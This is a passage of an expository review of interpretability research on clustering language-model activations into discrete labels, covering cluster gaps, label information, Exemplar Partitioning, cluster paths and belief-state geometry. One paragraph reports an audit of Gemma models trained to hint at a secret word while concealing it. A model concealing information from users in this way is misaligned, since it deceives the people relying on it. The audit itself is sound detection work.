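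These are activations of single tokens, which is what a cluster label is meant to describe. But the design favours gaps, because the tasks came from a fixed list and no prompt fell halfway between two of them. Gaps between the activations may therefore only reflect gaps in the data. Wu and Varshney also ran t-SNE before clustering where it improved the match. t-SNE reduces data to a few dimensions while keeping close neighbours together, and it can make weakly separated groups look far apart.

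The task clusters also contain finer clusters. K-means recovered the combination of an instruction's type and the particular input–output pair with an F1 score of 0.940 in LLaMA-7B, but only 0.465 in GPT-J-6B. The finer level matters for the computation because the answer depends on the input as well as the task. In translation, for example, it depends on which word is being translated.

### Averages over prompts and sentences

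Two studies from 2026 use ordinary language but average the activations of several tokens first. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average over whole prompts of 5 to 15 tokens. They gave three small models 30 prompts, ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions. They rescaled each activation to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. At each layer, they then computed a convergence index, the average distance from a category's prompts to all other prompts minus the average distance within the category.

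| Model | Highest index at any layer | With shuffled categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The index starts near zero and rises from about the middle of each network. Activations for prompts in the same category therefore end up closer together, and the comparison with shuffled categories shows that the geometry alone doesn't explain this. Pandey and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with attractors, which are regions that activations move toward.

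A high index doesn't require separate groups. The number h is evenly spread, with no gaps, but if we split it at zero and treat the two halves as categories, the average distance between the halves is 1 and the average distance within a half is 1/3. The index is then 0.67, higher than for any of the three models, and shuffling the categories would bring it down to about zero, as it did for the models. There is also reason for caution about the paper itself, because the caption of a figure on another of its measurements mentions "mock data".

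Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come closer to testing for gaps. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, move through a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in text before each move, producing 153,622 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the layer-15 activations of its tokens. They sampled 25,000 of these averages and reduced each from 2,880 numbers to 100, which kept 78 per cent of the variance.

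HDBSCAN left 77.1 per cent of these sentences unassigned, so Okcu and colleagues used K-means with 12 clusters for their main analysis, because it gives every sentence a label. They compared the clusters with separate annotations of what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The clusters matched these categories only weakly, with a normalised mutual information of 0.131, where 0 means the groupings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the annotations, which gpt-oss-20b wrote itself. In a check against the researchers' own labels, only 32 per cent of the sentences it had marked as checking earlier work were actually doing so.

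The clusters were still related to the model's decisions. Okcu and colleagues defined the commitment point as the moment after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0 per cent of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9 per cent of sentences at matching positions elsewhere in the same reasoning. Four clusters were more common than expected when the preferred move changed, whether from good to bad or the reverse.

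We can't assume the 77.1 per cent holds for single tokens, because averaging can fill the gaps between groups. If every token's activation is either 0 or 1, the average over a ten-token sentence can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averages over longer sentences can fall between those values. Averaging can also widen gaps, as Tony Plate warned about Elman's tree of words. For example, prompts about animals may form a tighter group than their individual tokens do.

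### Gaps or cuts

On this evidence, cluster labels for ordinary text probably divide a continuum more often than they mark separate groups. Activations do form dense patches, and there may be gaps between them where the data come in distinct kinds, as in Wu and Varshney's tasks. But HDBSCAN left about half the tokens in GPT-2 and over three quarters of the sentences in gpt-oss-20b unassigned, and known categories can score highly even if activations are spread smoothly. None of these experiments tests for gaps in the most important case, single tokens of ordinary text pooled over many texts. A good test would compare the clusters with those found in an artificial cloud of points that has the same overall shape but no groups.

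If there are no gaps between activations, the number of clusters and the position of their borders are partly the researcher's choice. But a border drawn through a continuum can still be in the right place for a given purpose. Age is continuous, but in many countries the right to vote depends only on whether a person is at least 18. The labels "under 18" and "18 or over" therefore tell us exactly who can vote, while a division at 30 would group voters in their twenties with children. The steep logistic function, with its two clusters split at zero, was a similar case.

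Gaps between clusters are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful label. In the example with the numbers ±10 and ±1, the clusters were far apart, but the label still missed everything the next layer used. A label's usefulness depends on whether the cluster borders fall where the model's behaviour changes sharply. An experimenter could check this by swapping pairs of activations that lie just across a border from each other, and comparing the effect with swaps between equally distant pairs within one cluster. If the border marks a real threshold, swaps across it should change the output more.

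## How much a label tells about a token and its activation

Even if the border between two clusters is arbitrary, a label may carry a lot of information about its token. Researchers have compared labels with parts of speech, words, text topics and a network's final answers. Most observed the activations without changing them, so their results bear mainly on the descriptive and predictive claims.

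### What kind of token it is

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) used K-means to sort the activations at each layer into 600 clusters, then compared the clusters with linguistic categories. A cluster matched a category, such as plural nouns, if at least 95 per cent of its words belonged to that category. In the last layer of the transformer BERT, 68.3 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech, and 75.5 per cent of the parts of speech had at least one matching cluster.

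At layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a larger and more recent model, only 27.5 per cent of the clusters matched. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hawasly and colleagues had first trained BERT to recognise these parts of speech, which shifts its upper layers towards encoding them. The measure would also count a cluster as a failure if it mixed nouns and verbs but grouped tokens by topic or by position in the sentence.

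Even when most clusters match a category, they can miss most of the categories. Hawasly and colleagues repeated the BERT test with a much finer set of grammatical tags, which record how each word combines with its neighbours. They found that 76.8 per cent of the clusters matched a tag, but only 25.9 per cent of the tags had a matching cluster.

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, derived its categories from the model's activations instead of starting with a list. The experimenter collected nearly 25 million activations at layer 20, subtracted their mean and rescaled them to equal length. He or she then ran k-means on a million of them to get 64 clusters, and split every cluster in two five times to get 2,048.

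Many of these clusters are easy to describe. One of the original 64 contains nouns. Its first split separates physical things from social and abstract ones, and the next divides these into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Several of the smallest clusters contain the word "in", one after verbs, another in medical texts and a third at the start of sentences, so a label can record some context as well as the word. Other splits are harder to explain. For example, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appear in both halves of a cluster of verbs.

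The experimenter used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to measure how coherent the clusters were. In each of 500 trials, the judge received two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. The judge identified the real cluster about 97 per cent of the time. When the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same layer, it succeeded about 79 per cent of the time.

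As the experimenter pointed out, each cluster had far more candidate examples than each SAE feature. The judge saw the 20 best examples of each. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, while the SAE's 65,536 features had only about 39 each. The judge therefore saw the top 0.01 per cent of a cluster's examples and about the top half of a feature's. Weak examples of SAE features are often hard to interpret, which could explain much of the difference.

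The best examples of a cluster were also the ones nearest its centroid, where offsets are smallest. The test therefore shows that the middle of a cluster is coherent, but a typical member might be much harder to recognise. The task was also easy in that 20 nouns stand out from a mixture of unrelated tokens even if the nouns have little else in common. That may be why the judge did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048.

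### The current word and the next one

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) used labels to follow how a word's activation changes from layer to layer. It estimated mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a label that identifies a token among 1,000 equally common words gives about 10 bits of information about the word.

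The estimate requires a countable set of states, and dividing each of an activation's 512 numbers into bins would have created far too many. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces and sorted their activations at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They did this for transformers trained to predict the next word, fill in missing words or translate.

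In the next-word model, labels in higher layers carried less information about the current word and more about the next word. In the model that filled in missing words, information about the current word fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. In the translation model, this information fell much less sharply than in the next-word model.

A label is a function of the activation, so it can't carry more information about the word than the activation does. Apart from estimation error, these figures are therefore lower bounds on the information about the word in the activation. When the information in the labels falls, the model may have discarded that information, or the information may have moved into the offsets. Suppose the word's identity accounts for most of the distance between activations in an early layer, and topic accounts for most of it in a later layer. K-means would group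 activations by word in the early layer and by topic in the later one, even if a probe could still identify the word perfectly in both.

Voita and colleagues also caution that mutual information in many dimensions is hard to estimate from a limited sample. They then checked the pattern with methods that don't use clusters.

### Regions built around real activations

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives a more detailed picture of what one label per token keeps. Exemplar Partitioning divides the activations at one layer into regions, each built around a real activation called its exemplar. It first estimates a centre, μ, from a sample of activations and moves every activation a to

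φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖,

which has length 1. Subtracting the centre matters because activations share a large common component that would otherwise make them all look alike. The distance between two activations then depends only on the angle between them.

The researcher chooses a percentile, p, which determines the distance threshold. If p is 1, about 1 per cent of the pairs in the sample are closer than the threshold. The algorithm then goes through the activations in batches. An activation within the threshold of an existing exemplar joins the nearest one's region, and any other activation can become a new exemplar. The process stops when a batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new regions. From then on, every activation gets the label of its nearest exemplar, so each token has exactly one label.

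Unlike K-means, this method doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of regions, which depends on p and the kind of text. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a p of 10 produced 203 regions and a p of 1 produced 20,295. With the same threshold at layer 20, chat produced 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and code 42.

Exemplars never move. When Rumbelow used the running mean of each region instead, this often led to a few huge regions that drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. But fixed exemplars make the result depend on the order of the data. For example, with a threshold of 4, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15, in that order, form three regions, with 1, 10 and 15 as exemplars. If 11 comes before 10 and 15, both fall within its range, and there are only two regions.

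Rumbelow measured this effect at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by building the regions five times at each of three thresholds, with the data in a different order each time. Rumbelow then compared each region's mean with the mean of its best match in the other builds, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular directions.

A single build is enough to predict roughly which regions will reappear. Rumbelow's measure is

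D = log₁₀(n c²),

where n is the number of members and c is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. Its rank correlation with stability was about 0.68. The fifth of regions with the highest D had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 to their matches, and the lowest fifth had 0.59 to 0.62. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so even the most stable regions don't return exactly.

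Small, dense regions are stable because any member would make much the same exemplar. Rumbelow thinks instability may be unavoidable where activations fill a large region evenly. If activations form a continuum there, the label partly reflects the order in which the data arrived.

Such labels can still be useful for description. Rumbelow tested them on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model on the same texts. In 17 versions, the secret word was among the four tokens whose vectors were closest to the mean of at least one such region. But an investigator who doesn't know the word must also choose the right region. A simple rule limited to the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained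 version found the word in 13 versions.

### Which scores measure the label alone

Once the regions are built, a researcher can record the region nearest to an activation, several of the nearest, or the distances to all of them. Only the first of these is a single label. Rumbelow's tests keep different amounts of this information, so not all of their scores measure how good the labels are.

| Test | What it keeps | Score | Comparison |
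|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts, 5,796 regions | Every token's similarity to one chosen region | 0.937 | 0.911 for the best SAE method, 0.946 for supervised probes |
| Classifying texts, 20,295 regions | The share of a text's tokens in each region | 90.5% of the accuracy with full activations | 100% |
| Classifying texts, one of 203 regions | The share of a text's tokens in that region | 0.641 | 0.652 for one number from the activations |
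| Reconstructing activations, 203 regions | The label and a strength for each token | 50% of the variance | 100% |

The first test comes from AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". Rumbelow used layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it and, for each concept, chose the region that worked best on 144 labelled texts. Rumbelow then scored each new text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens' activations and the region's mean. A benchmark score of 0.937 means a text with the concept outranks a text without it 93.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the concepts.

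This similarity is a continuous number, and a token can score highly even if it belongs to a different region. A bare label would show only whether any token fell inside the chosen region. When Rumbelow kept the same 5,796 regions but measured similarity to their exemplars instead of their means, the score fell from 0.937 to 0.832, although every token's label stayed the same. The test therefore measures how well a direction detects a concept. The regions are used to find good directions, and building them took about 1,100 times fewer activations than training the SAE.

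A classifier can also do well on the benchmark without using activations. A supervised one that only counted the words in each text scored 0.931, more than the best SAE method and almost as much as Rumbelow's regions.

The classification tests do use the bare label, but only after counting labels over a whole text. For a text of 100 tokens, the counts might show twelve tokens in region 40 and three in region 17. A classifier uses these counts to predict an attribute of the text, such as its news topic, its sentiment or the profession it describes. With all 203 regions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the classifier was right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for a classifier that used the average of the full activations.

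The ratio of these two accuracies is 82 per cent. It rises to 85 per cent with 1,193 regions, 89 per cent with 5,129 and 90.5 per cent with 20,295. Even with 20,295 regions, the classifier that used labels was about 87 per cent accurate and made roughly three times as many mistakes as the one that used activations.

As Rumbelow points out, the 90.5 per cent figure does not mean that a label keeps 90.5 per cent of the information in an activation. A few words often reveal a text's topic, whereas predicting the next token may require details that topic tests ignore. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, the model must represent the subject as plural to continue with "are" rather than "is". Two tokens in the same region could differ in whether the subject is plural, and this would not affect a news-topic classifier.

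The classifier did nearly as well with a single region as with a single number from the activations, but it didn't do very well with either. The gap widens with more inputs. The classifier was right 70.8 per cent of the time with five regions and 78.0 per cent of the time with five of the activation's 2,304 numbers.

To test reconstruction, Rumbelow replaced each activation with the centre plus a multiple of its region's direction. The multiple differed for each token, so the reconstruction kept a strength as well as a label. It still explained only 50 per cent of the variance with exemplars and 53 per cent with region means. Rumbelow also ran the rest of the model on the reconstructed activations. The scores for the model's output were between 0.46 and 0.54, on scales where 1 means no damage.

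That is close to a centroid-replacement test, but it measures the label imperfectly because of the extra strength, and 203 regions is a coarse division. In a related test, Rumbelow tried to change one attribute in the model's answers while preserving others. The score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.05 to 0.06 out of 1.

### Why finer regions stop helping

Multiplying the number of regions by a hundred, from 203 to 20,295, raised the ratio of accuracies by only 8.5 percentage points. On AxBench, 18,674 regions scored 0.930, slightly lower than 5,796 regions. This may be because a finer division splits a concept among several regions, while the detector can use only one.

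Rumbelow's explanation treats an activation as a weighted sum of features. Two activations are close together if they share the features with the largest weights, so coarse regions group tokens by those features. Suppose a colour word has a large weight for its colour, a smaller one for the language of the sentence and a still smaller one for its grammatical role. With ten colours, two languages and five roles, progressively finer regions would separate the 10 colours, then the 20 combinations of colour and language, then all 100 combinations, without a single region for "French" at any stage.

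A feature that always has a small weight therefore takes many regions to record, because the algorithm gives it separate regions only after separating everything with a larger weight. Even then, a person looking for what a region's members have in common may notice the word they share and overlook the grammatical role.

Rumbelow illustrated this with 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each had a number, one colour in brackets and a different colour at the end, both chosen from red, blue and yellow. The algorithm built its regions from the last token's activation at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A coarse threshold produced three regions, which matched the final colour perfectly. A finer one produced seven, which almost perfectly matched the six possible pairs of colours. With 29 regions the match was much worse, because the algorithm had begun to put prompts with the same pair into different regions.

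The blue in brackets did not have its own region at any threshold. Prompts with blue in brackets are in one region if they end in red and another if they end in yellow.

The activations still encoded the colour in brackets when they were divided into only three regions. The nearest region always corresponded to the final colour, the second nearest to the colour in brackets and the third to the absent colour. The label identified only three groups, but the order of the distances identified all six pairs, so the offset contained the information that the label had lost.

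But these distances don't divide an activation into separate features. An activation near both the red and the blue region isn't necessarily the sum of a red part and a blue part. Rumbelow also notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find more abstract features or features that depend on distant parts of a text.

### Predicting a network's answer

A more direct predictive test is how well the labels reproduce a network's own output. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) extended İrsoy and Alpaydın's idea of treating a network as a machine that moves between discrete states. They gave each image one label per chosen layer and called the sequence of labels its path.

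They measured paths in four ways:

- Complexity is the number of possible paths, found by multiplying the numbers of clusters in the layers.
- Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path.
- Agreement is the share of layers at which an image keeps its label after a disturbance, such as added noise.
- Faithfulness is how often a separate classifier, given only the path, predicts the network's answer.

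The last of these measures prediction, not faithfulness in the causal sense.

The main test used a small image network that sorts celebrity photographs into five categories (bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair). Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the activations at each of four layers. The last of these layers consists of five scores, one per category, and the network's output is the category with the highest score.

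| Labels available to the classifier | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 clusters in the last | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 clusters in the last | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 clusters in the last | About 90% |

The 71 per cent is surprisingly low, given that the five scores determine the answer and there are as many clusters as answers. It is low because K-means groups scores by distance, while the answer depends only on which score is highest. With two scores instead of five, for example, (2, 1) is much closer to (1, 2) than to (9, 1), but it gives the same answer as (9, 1).

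The earlier layers' labels improved the prediction even though those layers can affect the answer only through the last layer. They helped because they carried information about the last layer's activation that its label left out, so the last label alone was not sufficient. This is a failure of closure, as in the theory of Markov chains.

Labels can also change when the answer doesn't. Moderate noise in the images changed 10 per cent of the labels, and the reported accuracy was still 93 per cent. Somewhat more noise changed about a third of the labels, but accuracy remained above 85 per cent. Some of the distinctions between clusters therefore made little difference to the final answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler treat label changes as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable.

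They also applied the method to ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. They chose four layers and used 20 clusters in each of the first three and 100 in the last, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of these occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47 per cent of the images. Having fewer paths makes them easier to inspect but doesn't show that images on the same path are interchangeable. Each label also described a whole image, whereas a language model would need a label for every token.

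### Using the information and using the label

One of Kroeger and Bindschaedler's experiments comes closer to a causal question. They trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs and added a coloured patch to 90 per cent of the images, red for cats and blue for dogs. Most of the images they examined followed one of two paths. On one, 4,576 of 4,578 images had a blue patch, and on the other, 4,567 of 4,572 had a red one. When they randomised the patch colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 per cent.

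This shows that the network depends on the patch's colour and that the labels record it. But the experimenters changed the images, not the activations inside a cluster, so they didn't test the labels. The network might respond to the exact shade of red, which varies within a cluster, and be more confident about some images on a path than others. Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore describe their paths as statistical correlations, not causal explanations.

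The same problem affects the language-model studies. The Qwen experimenter inserted centroids into the model, and in two published examples the insertions redirected its text, but this shows only that centroids can steer the model.

The missing experiment for the cat and dog network is to swap activations that have the same label between two images on the same path, then measure how the network's confidence changes.

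## Experiments where the true hidden states are known

An experimenter who designs the process that generates the tokens knows which hidden states a model ought to track, and can calculate the best possible prediction after any sequence. The experimenter can then compare a set of labels with both. This comparison isn't possible with ordinary text, because nobody has an independent list of those states.

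### Why the likeliest state is not enough

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states an observer can't see. At each step, the current state emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on that state, and the process then moves to another state or stays in the same one. The belief state is the probability an ideal observer assigns to each hidden state given the tokens so far.

To update the belief after each token, the observer multiplies each state's probability by that state's chance of emitting the token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applying the transition probabilities then gives the belief about the state that will emit the next token.

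Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. State A emits the token "a" 80 per cent of the time and "b" 20 per cent of the time, and state B does the reverse. The process stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time. The observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in A. An "a" raises it to 0.8, and allowing for a possible change of state brings it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the same adjustment, a second "a" raises it to 0.84, and a "b" then lowers it to 0.55.

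| Tokens so far | Belief in A | Likeliest state | Chance that the next token is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.84 | A | 0.70 |
| a a b | 0.55 | A | 0.53 |

State A is the most likely state in both rows, but the best predictions differ, so a label that records only the most likely state is not sufficient. It isn't closed either, because the same label followed by the same token can lead to two different labels. If the next token is "b", the belief in A falls to 0.55 in the first row, so the label stays A, but it falls to 0.29 in the second row, so the label changes to B.

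More clusters would reduce the problem. If each label stood for one of ten equal bands of the belief in A, a prediction from the middle of the band would be off by at most 0.03. But the number of clusters needed grows quickly with the number of hidden states. With four states, a belief consists of three independent numbers, and bands of the same width give 220 possible combinations.

### Beliefs inside transformers

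Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. They trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

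Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional activations after the last layer to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the rest, and the fit improved as the transformer trained. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

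The activations therefore distinguish far more than three cases, and a three-valued label would lose most of that detail. The detail matters for prediction in Mess3 because beliefs that are far apart require different next-token probabilities.

Other processes have only a finite number of belief states. The Random–Random–XOR process emits two random bits, then a third bit that records whether the first two differ, and repeats. It has 36 possible belief states, so 36 well-placed clusters could in principle represent them exactly. But Shai and colleagues could recover the full set only by joining the activations from all the layers, so a label from any single layer would have missed part of the belief.

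Many of those 36 beliefs give the same next-token prediction. A simpler process shows why a model might still keep such beliefs separate. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the text begins. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start of the text and after a 1 followed by a 0. If the next token is 0, an observer who had already seen the 1 and 0 knows that a 1 will follow, while an observer who has seen only the new 0 can be just two-thirds sure. Grouping activations only by next-token prediction would merge the two cases and lose information that becomes useful one token later.

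In the Random–Random–XOR model, distances between represented beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

All this evidence is observational, and Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the model uses the beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes such a test on transformers trained to predict interacting agents. The experimenters replaced the part of an activation that encodes a belief with the belief from a different token sequence. The model's predictions then matched the ideal predictions for the inserted belief almost as closely as its normal predictions match the ideal predictions for its original belief. This is causal evidence that later computation uses the belief.

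*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar interventions on large language models. A belief includes information about the next token, so changing the belief may affect the output only through that information. The experimenters therefore also changed beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token prediction the same, and found that this still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

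Some beliefs may be nearly discrete. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence* (2026), 45 small models represent evidence about a hidden cause along one direction in the residual stream. The position along that direction depends on which way the evidence points but not on how much there is, so a label with a few values could capture the position well.

It is less clear whether language models represent ordinary text this way, because nobody knows what the hidden states would be. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and pyramids like those that beliefs about three or four states would form. The search grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder, not the activations themselves, and produced 13 candidates.

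If a position inside such a shape represents a belief, it should predict next-token probabilities better than any single SAE feature does. Five candidates passed this test near the corners, in the interior or both. In the results table, none of the three control groups built from random features passed, but according to its caption, one did.

The candidate with the strongest steering effect seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. It scored 0.419, but the control groups scored up to 0.358. Its position predicted better than the best single feature only near the corners, and did worse in the interior, where mixed beliefs would lie. This candidate is therefore weak evidence for a graded belief in ordinary text.

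### Four labels for four hidden states

A coarse label could still capture most of what matters even if the activations encode a full belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on ordinary transformers. These could use any activation, unlike the codebook network that Tamkin and colleagues trained on a 100-state machine.

X generated sequences from a process with four hidden states and six tokens. He kept the transition probabilities fixed and varied how strongly the tokens indicate the state. In the easy version, states 1, 2 and 3 each emit a characteristic token 72 to 78 per cent of the time. The range is 35 to 65 per cent in the medium version and 22 to 25 per cent in the hard version, where a single token gives little information about the state.

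For each version, X trained five transformers from different random seeds. Each had two layers and 64 numbers per activation. Training stopped once a model's prediction error was within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal observer's (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and all 15 models reached that threshold.

X then sorted the activations into four clusters with K-means. He matched each cluster to a hidden state so that the labels agreed with the true states as often as possible, and applied these fixed clusters to new sequences. By the usual numbering, the activations came from the end of the second layer, which was the last, so only the output step followed.

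### Whether the labels move like the states

X counted how often each label followed each other label and compared the resulting table with the true transition probabilities, using KL divergence averaged over the four states. Lower values mean a closer match. A table that made every transition equally likely would score about 0.37.

| Version | Trained transformer | Shuffled labels | Untrained transformer |
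|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.379 | 0.120 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.355 | 0.271 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.350 |

Shuffling preserves how often each label occurs but destroys the order. The trained models scored much better than this control in the easy and medium versions, so the order of their labels reflects the process in those versions, but it reflects almost nothing about the process in the hard version.

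The untrained transformers test whether that structure came from learning. In the easy version, they did about as well as the trained ones, so good transitions there are not evidence that training created the states. This is probably because a token often reveals the state that emitted it, and even random weights pass on information about the token. The clearest sign of learned structure in the experiment is in the medium version, where training improved the score in all five runs, by 0.049 on average.

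X included another control that clusters the last four tokens directly, without a network. This control scored 1.032 in the easy version and 0.964 in the medium one, far worse than the 0.359 for random labels, so beating the control is weak evidence that the network adds anything.

X also checked whether labels before the current one help predict the next, as they can when closure fails. In the easy version, knowing the current label reduced the average error in predicting the next label from 1.371 to 1.266 nats, and also knowing the label before it reduced the error by about another 0.011. The labels were close to a Markov chain but not exactly one. According to the published transition table, knowing the current true state would reduce the error in predicting the next true state by about 0.32 nats, three times the reduction from knowing the current label. In the medium version, the current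 label reduced the error by 0.032 nats and the label before it by another 0.005. In the hard version, both reductions were essentially zero.

The labels lost some of the information about the true states that the activations contained. In the easy version, the labels matched the true state 49.1 per cent of the time, while a linear classifier trained on the same activations was right 55.1 per cent of the time. The classifier was nearly as accurate as the evidence allowed, since the ideal observer was right 55.7 per cent of the time. In the hard version, the labels were right 29.1 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common state would be right about 37 per cent of the time.

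Choosing four clusters because there are four hidden states may also be a mistake. The process enters state 4 from any other state with a probability of at most 0.10 and stays there with a probability of 0.25. An ideal observer predicting the next token therefore never gives state 4 a probability above 0.25, so state 4 is never the single most likely state. A label for the most likely state would have only three values, and a label for the observer's full belief would need many more than four.

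### Whether the labels are faithful

X next ran the same-label swap at one position, with different-label swaps for comparison, and measured the change in the model's prediction over up to 48 pairs per model.

| Version | Change after a same-label swap | Change after a different-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Different-label swaps changed the prediction 27 times as much as same-label swaps in the easy version and 11 times as much in the medium version. In the easy version, a same-label swap changed the prediction by less than half the 0.02 nats that separated the model from the ideal observer. Four labels were therefore close to faithful on this test in the easy version, although the activations encoded beliefs in finer detail.

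The hard version shows why same-label swaps need to be compared with different-label swaps. Its four states emit such similar tokens that no swap could change the prediction much, so its same-label swaps had the smallest effect of any version. They still had a third of the effect of different-label swaps, which means much of the variation that mattered was inside the clusters.

The different-label swaps show that the model's output depends on this activation, but not that the cluster borders are special. Activations with the same label are usually closer together, so any division into compact groups would produce some difference between same-label and different-label swaps. X didn't compare swaps across a border with swaps between equally distant pairs inside a cluster, or run the swap test on untrained transformers.

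X's other intervention is closer to steering than to ordinary centroid replacement. He chose a target state, replaced the activation at position 12 with the centroid paired with that state, and compared the model's output with the target state's token probabilities. In the easy version, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong state's centroid raised it to 0.938. In the medium version, the right centroid reduced it from 0.385 to 0.188, and the wrong one raised it slightly to 0.394.

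Intervening with the wrong centroid tests whether any centroid would have the same effect. In the hard version, the divergence was 0.0393 without an intervention, 0.0223 with the right centroid and 0.0228 with the wrong one, so almost none of the improvement depended on which state the centroid represented.

A score of 0.323 is better than it looks, because the target is the prediction of an observer who is certain of the current state. The process can always change state between tokens, so an ideal observer is never that certain, and the centroid of a cluster of uncertain beliefs can't be expected to match a certain one. Even an observer who knew that the previous state was state 1 would give state 1 only a 0.70 probability now, and in the easy version that observer's prediction would differ from the target by at least 0.18.

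With a different set of transition probabilities, the transition score again worsened from 0.158 in the easy version to 0.324 in the medium and 0.466 in the hard. The hard score was worse than the 0.408 for random labels. Passing the activations through an SAE before clustering didn't help, and it made the medium and hard scores worse.

X also found that a linear map could recover beliefs from untrained transformers about as well as from trained ones. In the medium version, the KL divergence from the correct beliefs was 0.0247 for untrained models and 0.0246 for trained ones. A map that used only the last four tokens did better than either. These results are a reason for caution about evidence from probes, but they don't overturn Shai and colleagues' finding that the fit improved during training on a different process.

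The study is a single-author preprint that covers tiny models, one layer and one position. X supplied the number of clusters and used the true states to name them, neither of which is possible with ordinary text. He added the untrained transition control after the main runs. X says that the benchmark gives "no support for literal discrete neural states". The swaps are still direct evidence that a coarse label can preserve nearly all of a next-token prediction when the tokens reveal a lot about the states. They don't test whether a label preserves the information used in later layers or at later tokens.

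### Discrete behaviour from continuous motion

A network can also produce the statistics of discrete states without storing them as separate points. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model's. Each network received random noise at every step, which it could use to determine its outputs.

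Torre and colleagues found that the network had a single resting point, although one might expect a separate one for each hidden state, with the network jumping between them. The network settled at this point from every starting position when there was no noise, but with noise its state moved around a closed loop, slowly through some regions and quickly through others.

In a network trained on two hidden states, the slow regions correspond to the two states, so K-means would probably find them. But a region label would omit how close the network is to leaving. Inside a slow region, noise gradually pushes the network's state towards an exit zone, where two groups of three neurons become active and start a rapid move to the other region. When Torre and colleagues silenced these neurons, the network stayed trapped in its current region. When they doubled the neurons' activity, the network overshot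 the other region. Changing the noise input to unrelated neurons did not stop the switching.

The offset therefore helps determine what happens next. The network's chance of leaving the slow region depends on where inside the region its state is, whereas in the hidden Markov model it imitates, the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the process has been there.

The number of slow regions can also differ from the number of hidden states. Torre and colleagues trained networks on chains of two to five hidden states whose output probabilities changed gradually from one end to the other. The longer chains didn't produce more slow regions. Instead, the networks' output weights mapped positions on the loop to the intermediate probabilities. Clustering with K = 5 on the longest chain would produce five clusters, but some of their borders wouldn't separate distinct regions.

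These recurrent networks generate sequences from noise, so their mechanism may not occur in transformers. But the results show that a network that imitates a discrete process need not have discrete internal states.

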